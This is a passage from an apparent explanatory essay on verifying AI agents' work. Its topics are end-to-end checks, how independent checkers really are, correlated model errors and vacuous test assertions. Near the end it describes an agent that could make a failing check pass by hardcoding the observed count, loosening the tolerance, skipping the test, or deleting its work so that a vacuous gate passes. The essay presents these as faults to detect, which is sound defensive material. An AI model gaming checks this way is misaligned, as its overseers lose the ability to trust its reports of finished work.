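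An early check can also wrongly suggest that an action failed. On Penkov and colleagues' machine, the command to abort a run returns at once, but the shutdown takes about 30 seconds. *Verified Tool Calls* handles such delays by letting a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. The agent can then check again later without repeating an action that may already have worked.

An old request can undo a result after the agent has correctly confirmed it. Suppose the agent tries to put a ticket on hold, gets no response, closes the ticket instead and confirms that it is closed. The delayed request then arrives and puts the ticket on hold. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) guards against this by checking the state when the tool reports completion and again after each remaining step of any older attempt. An agent that has retried something should make sure its earlier attempts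 have ended before its final check.

### Why confirming each step does not confirm the result

The ticket system confirmed every one of the agent's 212 closures, and the job was still incomplete. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why confirmations of this kind cannot replace a check of the result. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B:

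1. Computer A reads the file from its disk.
2. The copying program passes the data to the network software, which splits them into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to computer B.
4. The network software on B passes the data to the copying program there.
5. Computer B writes the file to its disk.

When computer A sends a file to computer B, errors can enter at any step, including while a computer moves data within its own memory. Saltzer and colleagues recommend a check that covers all the steps, rather than trying to make each one perfect. B reads the new file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short value that will almost certainly differ if the data have changed. A compares this value with the checksum of the original file and restarts the transfer if the two differ. B has to read from the disk because the copy in its memory would not show an error made while writing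 the file to disk.

They also describe a case at M.I.T. in which programmers assumed that transfers were reliable because the network verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. These swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

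Each of those checksums was correct for the part it covered. The ticket system's 212 confirmations were also correct, but the agent had already made its mistake when it turned the company's request into a rule. An end-to-end check has to compare the tickets with the original request.

The same paper distinguishes confirming that a message arrived from confirming that the receiver acted on it. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a notice for every message it delivered, but the notice was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the other computer had done the work. Agents face the same problem with tools that reply as soon as they accept a request. Penkov and colleagues found that their machine accepted one malformed command and then discarded it without logging it. The sender believed that a power supply was on when it was still off, and only a separate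 reading of the power supply could have revealed the error.

Checking individual steps still saves work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 messages less than 1 per cent. Resending only the lost messages takes much less work than restarting the transfer after every failure. Likewise, an agent that confirms each closure can retry a failed one at once. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat lower-level checks as a way to improve performance and rely on the final check for the guarantee.

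"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls its argument a guideline and warns that the ends must be identified with care. In the ticket job, the path ends at the ticket system if the company only wants the tickets closed, but at the customers if it wants their problems solved.

### Degrees of independence

Few re-observations share nothing at all with the action. The table compares four that someone could make after the ticket job.

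| Re-observation | What it shares with the action | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A search for "more than 30 days" in the session that closed the tickets | The filter and the session | The misreading, and closures that never became permanent |
| The same search over a new connection | The filter | The misreading |
| A search that the agent writes after rereading the request | The agent | A misreading that the agent repeats |
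| A colleague's review of all open tickets on the website | The ticket system's dates | Wrong dates in the ticket system |

The parts a check shares with the action matter only if they could be wrong. If the company trusts the dates in its ticket system, it has no reason to look for a second source of dates. An error is more likely in the agent's reading of the rule, and a different reader may or may not make the same mistake.

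Because a check's independence depends so much on its route, the agent should describe that route in its report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends stating what a check covered and where, separately from how confident the agent is. "I verified that no overdue tickets remain" could describe any row of the table, while "I searched for open tickets with more than 30 days since the last reply and found none" lets the company spot the error immediately.

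An independent look can still be imprecise. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent opened the files it had generated and counted their rows, but missed that the links in a network had to point in a particular direction. Rhodes gives the example of a check that covered only one of a rule's three requirements. That check could read trustworthy data and react to changes in them without testing the other two requirements.

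Penkov and colleagues deliberately used an imprecise measurement. Before sending a mirror away for X-ray measurement, they measured its total thickness with an optical instrument on the same day. This measurement did not depend on the deposition rates either, but it gave a single figure for 30 pairs of layers and the base layer beneath them. They held back mirrors that had peeled or were more than 3 per cent too thin, so a mirror that was 20 per cent too thick could have gone through.

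In the ticket job, 788 tickets are still open after the run, and 14 of them are overdue. A colleague who opens 20 of the 788 at random and reads the dates will miss all 14 about 70 per cent of the time. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence against this error, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. With 200 random tickets, the chance of missing all 14 falls below 2 per cent and the ratio rises to about 60. The agent's search for tickets over 30 days covers all 788 but returns 0 whether or not the error is present, so its ratio is 1.

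## Who should do the checking

Asking somebody else to check the ticket job helps only if the new checker would not misread the rule in the same way. That depends on what the checker inherits from the builder, the agent that did the work. The company has four main options:

| Checker | Conversation | Interpretation of the task | Training | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, same conversation | All of it | The builder's | The same | The builder's |
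| The same model, fresh context | None, unless someone passes it on | Its own, unless it reads the builder's code or notes | The same | Whatever the designer grants |
| A different model | None, unless someone passes it on | Its own, with the same exception | Different, but overlapping | Whatever the designer grants |
| An ordinary program | None | That of whoever wrote it | None, though its author may be a model | None needed beyond reading |

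An agent that checks its own work rereads the rule with "more than 30 days" already in its code, tests and notes, all of which it can edit. A fresh context removes that text, but the agent that did the work can easily put it back. If it tells a second agent to "confirm that no ticket with more than 30 days without a reply is open", the second agent will find none. The checker should get the company's request word for word.

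An ordinary program applies the same condition every time, whether the condition is right or wrong.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that two checkers each miss 40 per cent of wrong jobs, about the rate that Luo and colleagues measured for agents checking their own work. If m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m) = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

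At a correlation of 0, the checkers miss incorrect jobs independently of each other, and at 1 they always miss the same ones. The last column of the table also assumes that each checker rejects 10 per cent of correct jobs, that these rejections have the same correlation as the misses, and that half of all jobs are correct.

| Correlation | Wrong jobs that both miss | Second checker's miss rate where the first has missed | Chance that a job is correct after two passes |
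|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 40% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 70% | 75% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 69% |

A single pass already gives 69 per cent, so at a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing. But two checkers that err independently reject more correct jobs, 19 per cent between them compared with 10 per cent for one.

A more accurate second checker can make up for some overlap between its misses and the first one's. If the first checker misses 40 per cent of wrong jobs, the second misses 20 per cent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 18 per cent of wrong jobs get past both. That is nearly as good as the 16 per cent that would get past both if the second checker missed 40 per cent but was fully independent.

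### Knight and Leveson's experiment

This arithmetic mattered to engineers long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Some engineers also proposed running two versions and treating agreement as proof that the output was correct, so that they wouldn't have to work out the expected result. Both ideas depend on the versions failing independently.

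*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

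Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither studying at different universities nor having more experience prevented shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

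Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for shared faults, and both bear on any second checker. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody. Compilers and tests may also remove individual slips first, so that the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. This second explanation applies to a checker that looks at an agent's finished work after several rounds of testing and repair.

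Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion, which concerned one small program, was that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They did not claim that extra versions are useless.

### Programs written separately by models

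Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied the same question with twelve language models instead of students. The models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 40.8 per cent of programs that failed three basic tests, then looked at which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

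On average, 65.9 per cent of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the share was 71.8 per cent. The calculation assumes that all contest tests are equally difficult, which they aren't, so hard tests probably account for part of the excess. But the reason two programs fail together doesn't matter to somebody relying on them to catch each other's errors.

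Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much a majority vote would help. On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time, while a vote of three programs did so 90 per cent of the time and a vote of five 91 per cent. These gains were 43 or 44 per cent of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell to 27 per cent with three programs and 24 per cent with five. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the model. No combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 98 per cent.

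Failures that look different can have one cause. For one problem, the researchers found 16 different patterns of failed tests among 34 faulty programs. Most of these patterns came from the same mistake. The programs used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged on it.

The study did not include the largest models available, and contest problems are small and precisely worded. The researchers argue that precise wording should make the models' errors more independent, because models can misread vague requirements in the same way. But the study tested models on writing programs, and a model may be better at spotting a mistake than at avoiding it.

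### When models give the same wrong answer

Two checkers can also agree on the same wrong answer, which makes it look confirmed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

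Models from the same company were more likely to agree on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on them more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Coming from a different company is therefore weak evidence that a checker will make different mistakes.

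Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the builder's answer if the two match. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions the builder gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, it will accept 30 per cent of the builder's errors. If it picked its wrong answers at random, it would accept about 17 per cent. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

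More recent studies had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers, but the sample was tiny and the overlap was not statistically significant.

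Kim and colleagues found that accurate models err more alike, which seems to conflict with the results on the contest problems, where the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of the others. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong choices, while the contest study counted failures on the same tests, so both findings can be right. Some agreement may also come from badly written questions. Neither result gives a correlation that a designer could use unchanged in the formula for another kind of work.

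### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also go easy on its own work because it prefers its own way of writing. This preference is well documented for prose. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares a judge's preference for a related model with human ratings and with the preferences of six unrelated judges, and finds that the judge favors the related model more than these comparisons justify for most pairs. Reasoning models also show this bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found it in two reasoning models, and in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking showed some of the strongest effects.

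The evidence for self-preference is much weaker where the work has a definite right answer. *Style, Not Self* (2026) gave models pairs of programs without naming their authors. Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek also chose Claude's 64 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so 63 per cent of the time. When only one program had a written description of what it did, Claude picked it 84 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed differences in style, no significant self-preference remained. DeepSeek, whose own programs were terse, preferred the other model's code throughout.

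In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models received corrections to drafts they had written earlier in the same conversation. An ordinary program had confirmed that each correction was an improvement. The study did not find the models more reluctant to accept these corrections than corrections to another model's draft.

A company that wants its ticket function checked therefore has more reason to worry about the builder and checker making the same mistakes than about an agent favoring its own work. It should still keep the builder's confident summary from the checker, since thorough documentation may make a wrong answer more persuasive than a brief correct one.

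### A fresh context or another provider

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April compared two of the four checkers directly. Before the main runs, they registered the hypotheses that a verifier in a fresh context would find more faults than the builder's own tests and that changing the verifier's provider would make a difference, for better or worse.

The study used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. The researchers wrote the service for documents and payments, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the one for booking rooms, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the one for lending equipment. The three services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a small edit to a correct program, and the visible tests missed it but a hidden test suite caught it.

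Each of the five runs per service went as follows:

1. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and a few visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and revised them for up to five rounds.
2. A verifier in a fresh context wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers then froze those tests.
3. The verifier read the program and added more tests, including some for small planted changes that its first tests had missed.
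4. The researchers ran each set of tests on the seeded faults. A test counted only if it also passed on the correct reference program.

In one version of steps 2 and 3 the verifier was again Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in another it was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Tests written by | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| The same model, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
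| The same model, both steps | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both steps | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, 1 less often, and the other 34 equally often. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). Compared with GPT-5.5, the same-model verifier detected 13 faults more often and none less often (p = 0.0005).

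Most of the informative faults were of one type. In the documents service, for example, a key that prevents double payments has to be tied to the user, so that it still works after a new login. The builder programmed this correctly every time but never tested it. In ten cases, a seeded fault tied such a key, or a similar marker for paging through results, to the login session instead. The builder's tests detected none of these faults, while the same-model verifier detected six.

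Between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of the verifiers' tests were wrong because they failed the correct program, mostly where the specification left the behaviour open. But a rule that blocked release after any failed test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the full same-model verifier. A large suite makes this likely. If each test has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong test.

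The count was initially 14 of 15 because the researchers' test program could not run tests of a common type and reported them as failures. The builder exposed this fault by objecting that the errors came from the way the tests were called. None of the bad tests led the builder to break a correct program. Sion and April conclude that a person should see the disputed tests and the builder's objections, not just the word "block".

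The builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs of the study, so the verifiers never had to catch a real misreading by the builder. The experiment measured how completely each verifier tested a specification that the builder had understood. It also did not isolate the effect of changing providers, because it compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, or it may have done less work, since it used a little over half as many tokens. Because GPT-5.5 replaced the same-model verifier, the study does not show what the two would catch together.

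The gain from a fresh context was also uneven. On the loans service, the builder's tests and the same-model verifier's tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. No checker in the comparison, including GPT-5.5, caught the fifteenth.

### Faults that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to see

Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that models from the same family share training and therefore blind spots, so a reviewer from the builder's family tends to miss what the builder missed. If that reviewer has only the code, it can check the code for internal consistency but not against what the user wanted.

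Three small experiments support part of this. In each, Zietsman planted one bug apiece in five functions and had a model review every function five times without a specification. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. It did worse when the code broke a professional convention. In all five reviews of a function for interpolating interest rates, it flagged a different concern and approved the wrong formula.

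The third experiment used four coding tools: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which ran on another Claude model. One function, which applied a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, contained an error that none of the four noticed in any of 20 reviews. Another function, for aircraft fuel reserves, had the figures for jets and piston aircraft swapped. Gemini caught this error every time, and the other three never did. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule.

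Related models did not always share these blind spots. Claude and Amazon Q ran on related models, but Claude caught a bug in the code for checking ship numbers in all five reviews, and Amazon Q missed it every time. Test scenarios written in advance caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them knowing where the bugs were. The results show that shared blind spots exist but provide little evidence of how common they are, because each experiment used only five functions, with bugs chosen to suit the hypothesis.

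### How both results can be right

Sion and April's verifier had the full specification and looked for behaviour the builder had forgotten to test. What a model forgets varies between attempts, so the same model can catch the omission on a second attempt. Zietsman's reviewers had no specification and needed a fact that was missing from the code. A second attempt by the same model does not supply that fact, and another model helps only if it happens to have that fact.

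The cause of the mistake therefore matters more than who the checker is. Misreading "30 days or more" is probably a slip, and the same model would likely read the words correctly in a fresh context. If the company had asked the agent to close tickets "after a month", several models might all settle on 30 days, and their agreement would not show whether the company meant a calendar month. Somebody would have to ask the company. A fresh context also helped with this in Sion and April's study, where the verifier raised at least one open question in 91 per cent of runs when it worked from the specification before seeing the code.

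Zietsman sums up the remedy as "Diversity reduces correlation. Specification eliminates circularity." The second claim is too strong if the checker has to interpret the specification, because two models can misread the same text. But it explains why a same-model checker with the original request may help more than a different model with only the code.

An experiment could settle more of this if it used tasks that builders actually misunderstand and equally good verifiers from two providers. Each verifier would work with and without the specification. The researchers would record which faults each one missed, then calculate how strongly the misses correlate for slips, misreadings and missing facts separately. Until someone does this, a designer can run two candidate checkers on the same set of known faults and count how many both miss.

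### What an ordinary program can take over

A program doesn't share the builder's training, so it is the natural choice for checking any part of a claim that can be stated exactly. In a pilot study, *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) compared simple program checks with a language-model judge. A small model answered questions that required four linked facts. Programs checked, for example, whether an answer was present and of the right type. The same small model served as the judge and examined only what the programs had let through.

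The program checks led to eight corrections and the judge to one. This isn't a fair comparison, since the judge saw only what was left after the program checks, and the pilot had just 47 runs on five questions. The judge also rejected all five plans it reviewed, with objections that no plan could have met. Afoud and Wu blame the set-up, arguing that a judge with the same weaknesses as the builder can only agree, which adds nothing, or object without a basis.

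The program checks also missed errors. In one run the model looked for an explorer's father and found the wrong man. Each later step built on that mistake, but the programs passed every intermediate answer because each had the right form and appeared in a source text. The judge caught only one error, a placeholder given as an answer, which seven program checks had accepted. Three lines of code could then catch that error in future. Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge during development, turning each recurring catch into a program check, and keeping the judge for questions of meaning that no program can settle.

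In the ticket job, a program can check that each of the 226 listed tickets is closed. But a person or a model still has to read the wording of the request to tell whether 226 is the right number.

### What verification standards require

Engineers of critical systems treat independence as a property of the organisation as well as of the checker. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers sets out rules for this in its standard 1012. The 2004 edition, which IEEE (2005) published as the *Standard for Software Verification and Validation*, distinguishes three kinds of independence. (IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition that also covers hardware and whole systems.)

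- Technical independence means that people outside the development team form their own view of the system. Colleagues who share the developers' assumptions or tools may overlook the errors that those assumptions hid from the developers.
- Managerial independence means that the verifiers choose what to examine, how and when. They report to the developers and to management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
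- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the verifiers' budget, so they cannot cut a check short by moving the money.

The standard describes five arrangements, ranging from a separate organisation with all three kinds of independence to reviewers inside the development team with very little of any. It links them to the stakes, and regulations generally require the fully separate form where a failure could kill people or cause major financial loss. NASA, which divides independence in a similar way, reports that fresh analysts found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, even though its best engineers had worked on them.

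Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. Technical independence concerns the checker's context and model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own loop does not start, configure or stop the checker. In place of financial independence, they require that the checker's objective not depend on the builder's success, because a checker rewarded for passing work has the same incentive as the builder. They add two rules. The builder sees the failing cases but not the tests, so that it cannot write its program to fit them. The checker reports faults but does not repair them, because a checker that makes repairs becomes a second builder.

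The standard's technical requirement applies least well to AI agents, because a model from another provider may make many of the same errors, whereas people at another organisation bring different habits. The managerial requirement applies almost unchanged, and agents break it whenever they write the instructions for their own reviewer. In the ticket job, the company's system should start the checker after every run, give it the original request and read-only access to the tickets, and send the checker's findings to the company and the agent at the same time.

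## Assertions that pass whatever happened

Even a separate checker that has the company's exact request can write a check that cannot fail. Suppose it searches the ticket system after the agent's run and expects to find no overdue tickets:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets
WHERE status = 'opened' AND days_without_reply >= 30;
```

The threshold is right this time, but the check searches for tickets with the status "opened", while the ticket system stores the status as "open". The search therefore returns 0 and the check passes, although 14 overdue tickets are still open. It would also have returned 0 before the run, when there were 226. A database usually raises no error when a search uses a status that doesn't exist, so the easiest way to notice the mistake is to run the same search before the agent starts and see whether it returns 226.

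Test code usually makes the comparison with an assertion, a line that fails the test unless a stated condition is true. An assertion can become unable to fail in several ways, most of which a reader can spot in the code.

### Values that the test supplies

The following Python test appears to check that a function closes ticket 4521:

```
system.get_ticket = Mock(return_value=Ticket(status="closed"))
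close_overdue(system)
assert system.get_ticket(4521).status == "closed"
```

The first line replaces the ticket system's lookup with a mock, a stand-in that always returns a closed ticket. The test therefore passes even if `close_overdue` does nothing. Bromley's *The Problem With Your AI Tests* gives a similar example with a customer record and warns that the line setting the value may be at the top of the file, far from the assertion. To find this fault, a reader has to trace the asserted value to its origin. If the value comes from the test's setup, the passing test is no better evidence of the work than an agent's note that the job is done. The fix is to put an open ticket into a test copy of the ticket system, run the function and read the ticket back.

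A test can also recalculate the expected result with the same formula as the code:

```
days = 30
expected = days > 30
assert should_close(days) == expected
```

This test repeats the code's logic, so it cannot reveal that "more than 30" was a misreading. The warning sign is a formula where one would expect a plain value. Writing `assert should_close(30) == True`, with the company's words "30 days or more" in a comment, fixes the problem. In one of Bromley's examples, the test calculates a price with tax twice and compares the two results, without ever calling the function.

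Other assertions check the code's output but accept almost any value. Bromley shows a test for a 10 per cent discount on two items at 1,000 each. The total should be 1,800, but the test asserts only that it is not negative and that some discount and some adjustments exist, so a total of 0 or 5,000 would pass. In the ticket job, `assert closed_count >= 0` could never fail, because a count is never negative. A quick way to find such assertions is to ask which wrong values they would accept.

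### Assertions about an empty list

Suppose the company has saved the numbers of the 226 overdue tickets, and a test goes through them one by one:

```
for ticket in fetch(overdue_ids):
    assert ticket.status == "closed"
```

If the program reads the wrong file and `overdue_ids` is empty, the loop has nothing to go through and the assertion never runs. Another version looks safer because its assertion is outside the loop:

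```
still_open = [t for t in fetch(overdue_ids) if t.status != "closed"]
assert not still_open
```

This code collects the tickets that are not closed and asserts that there are none. An empty list contains no open tickets, so the test passes again. The two versions are logically equivalent. For a set of tickets S and a property p,

∀x ∈ S: p(x) ⇔ ¬∃x ∈ S: ¬p(x)

"Every ticket in S is closed" means the same as "S contains no unclosed tickets", so both are true when S is empty.

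The repair for both is to count the tickets first:

```
tickets = fetch(overdue_ids)
assert len(tickets) == 226
```

The expected number has to come from the list that the company saved before the run. If the agent had made the list with its own filter, the expected number would be 212 and the test would pass. The right minimum also depends on the job. Next month there may be no overdue tickets, and a test that required at least one would raise a false alarm. The test could instead require that the search found some open tickets, which a busy support desk will nearly always have.

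### Vacuous checks

Bhardwaj and colleagues define this fault generally. A gate accepts or rejects an agent's result by applying a condition P to the files the agent was working on. The gate is vacuous if P(∅) is true, where ∅ means those files are missing or empty, so an agent can pass it by deleting its work.

One of their own gates had this fault. In a task to repair a ledger whose transactions did not reconcile, the gate tested whether total debits equalled total credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are 0 and no transaction lacks a category, so an agent could have passed by deleting every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not test for that. A reviewer reading the gate line by line would find nothing wrong, because each condition is a correct requirement. The repaired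 gate checks that all the original transaction numbers are still present, so it also catches an agent that deletes only the rows that don't reconcile.

The citation checker that built its search pattern from its own list of genuine references could search a document containing citations and find none. Its pattern did not match the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", so the checker had nothing to reject. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an invented citation is especially likely to name a series of law reports that is not on the list, which made the checker especially likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch. The documentation claimed that the checker would flag any citation that was not a real case, and a reader would have had to compare that claim with the code to see that it was false.

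A broader search pattern, such as one that matches a number, an abbreviation and another number, would have found the citation. The gate should then report a series that isn't on its list as unresolved, because the series may still be genuine.

A check can also pass a document that has the required headings but no content. One gate required seven headings in runbooks, which are written procedures for operating a system, and it passed a runbook with nothing under any of them. After the researchers repaired this gate, three similar gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing terms still accepted documents with only headings.

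### How many vacuous checks the researchers found

Bhardwaj and colleagues report 47 vacuous gates in a catalogue of 69 tasks that had passed review and shipped to users. Their own breakdown suggests a lower number:

| Defect | Count |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted faulty work | 20 |
| The gate still accepted faulty work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
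| The gate rejected correct work | 2 |

Only the 34 defects in the first two rows are false passes. The researchers later found ten more false passes caused by empty lists when they planted a new kind of fault.

The researchers also searched the tests for their own software and found 14 vacuous ones among 2,811 test functions, or about 0.5 per cent. Three of these were security tests. One was meant to check that no tool accepted a file path, but it still passed after the researchers stopped the software from registering any tools. Another of the 14 came from a developer who was fixing the same fault elsewhere that day. The first version of the search program recognised assertions inside a loop but missed tests that collect failures and then assert that there are none.

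The researchers measured their own code, so their figures cannot show how common vacuous checks are elsewhere. The figures are still a good reason to search for such checks automatically, since people who knew the fault well overlooked it.

### Vacuous proofs

The same fault can occur in formal mathematics. Lean is a language whose compiler verifies proofs. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. For example, one can prove anything about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are none. The compiler rightly accepts such a proof, but the theorem is useless.

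Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, look for such theorems when models translate formulas from a mathematical reference work into Lean. Their vacuity check has two parts:

1. It tries a few trivial proof methods. If one of them proves the theorem, the statement may be true merely because of how the model defined its terms.
2. It replaces the conclusion with an unrelated placeholder and compiles the original proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

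Mei and Douglas added the check after a failure with a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The Lean version assumed that a list of these zeros was complete and that it had a certain order, which could not both be true. A model had translated the Lean statement back into English, and a second model had judged the translation faithful to the source. Nobody noticed the contradiction until somebody reviewed the proof.

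Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity check with numerical tests and reviews by language models. On 471 statements from their own project, 5 of the 105 that the combined method accepted were wrong, compared with 28 of 178 for GPT-5.5 judging alone. But the combined method also flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5. They chose this strictness deliberately, and it suits a library whose users will build on every theorem, but it would create too much work for a company that had to review each false alarm about a ticket.

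### Branches and swallowed errors

Some tests contain a separate assertion for each possible outcome:

```
result = close_ticket(4521)
if result.ok:
    assert result.status == "closed"
else:
    assert result.error is not None
```

This test passes if the ticket closes, or if it stays open and the system returns an error message. Bromley found the same pattern in a test for refunding a payment. The warning sign is an `if` with assertions in both branches. Whoever writes the test should decide beforehand which outcome is correct for this ticket and assert only that one. A second test can use a ticket that the system should reject.

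Error handling can hide a failure as well:

```
try:
    assert system.get_ticket(4521).status == "closed"
except Exception:
    print("Could not read ticket 4521")
```

The last two lines are probably there in case the connection drops. But a failed assertion in Python is also an exception, so if the ticket is open, the code catches the failure, prints a misleading message and lets the test pass. The best fix is usually to remove the error handling and let the test fail. If dropped connections are common, the test can catch only the connection error and record the result as unresolved.

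Sometimes the code gives hardly any hint that an assertion never runs. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) describes an example in Django, a widely used web framework whose tests are mostly written by people. One test gave a function bad input and was supposed to confirm that the function raised an error and issued a warning about an outdated option. Python finishes nested checks of this kind in reverse order, so the check for the warning finished first. Because the error was already under way, that check ended without looking for the warning. The test would have passed even if somebody had deleted the warning from Django. Two separate tests would have avoided the problem.

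### Stand-ins that accept too much

Tests often use a stand-in because the real system is slow or because a mistake in it would affect customers. A stand-in for the ticket system might look like this:

```
class FakeTickets:
    def close(self, ticket_id):
        return "success"
```

Suppose the real system refuses to close a ticket while a refund is pending, but the stand-in used for testing accepts every request. A function that ignores refusals will pass all its tests and then leave tickets open in the real system. A reader can recognise this kind of stand-in because its code never returns a refusal. One repair is to add the real system's refusals to the stand-in. Another is to run at least a few tests against the real system or a full test copy of it.

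The installer test with the fake Python interpreter had the same weakness. It asserted only that the installer requested the right version of the software. The installer always did, so the assertion passed both before and after Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the installer. Their rule is that a stand-in must reject whatever the real system rejects.

Agents seem to use stand-ins (mocks) more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Of the commits that changed tests, 36 per cent of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of the others. They identified mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock" and "fake", so they did not measure how many were too permissive. They also note that a test with a mock is reassuring only while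 the mock matches the real implementation. An accurate mock may therefore become too permissive if the real system gains new rules.

### Assertions chosen after the result is known

An assertion may be perfectly capable of failing and still provide little evidence, because the agent chose it after seeing the result. In the ticket job, suppose a test expects 226 closures, and the agent sees it fail because there were only 212. The agent could get a passing test in several ways:

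- It could copy the observed number into the test: `assert closed == 212`.
- It could allow a difference of up to 20 tickets: `assert abs(closed - 226) <= 20`.
- It could delete the test or mark it to be skipped.

Each of these changes can be legitimate in other circumstances, because measurements need some tolerance and tests can be wrong. The system that wrote its tests first produced more correct functions when it could revise them. A change is justified when the reason for it comes from the requirement and not only from the result. A physical measurement may justify a tolerance of 3 per cent, as for the X-ray mirrors, where the researchers set that limit in advance, but nothing in the company's request justifies leaving up to 20 tickets open. An agent that changes a test should therefore keep the original in its record and explain the change. It should also count skipped tests separately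 from passed ones in its report.

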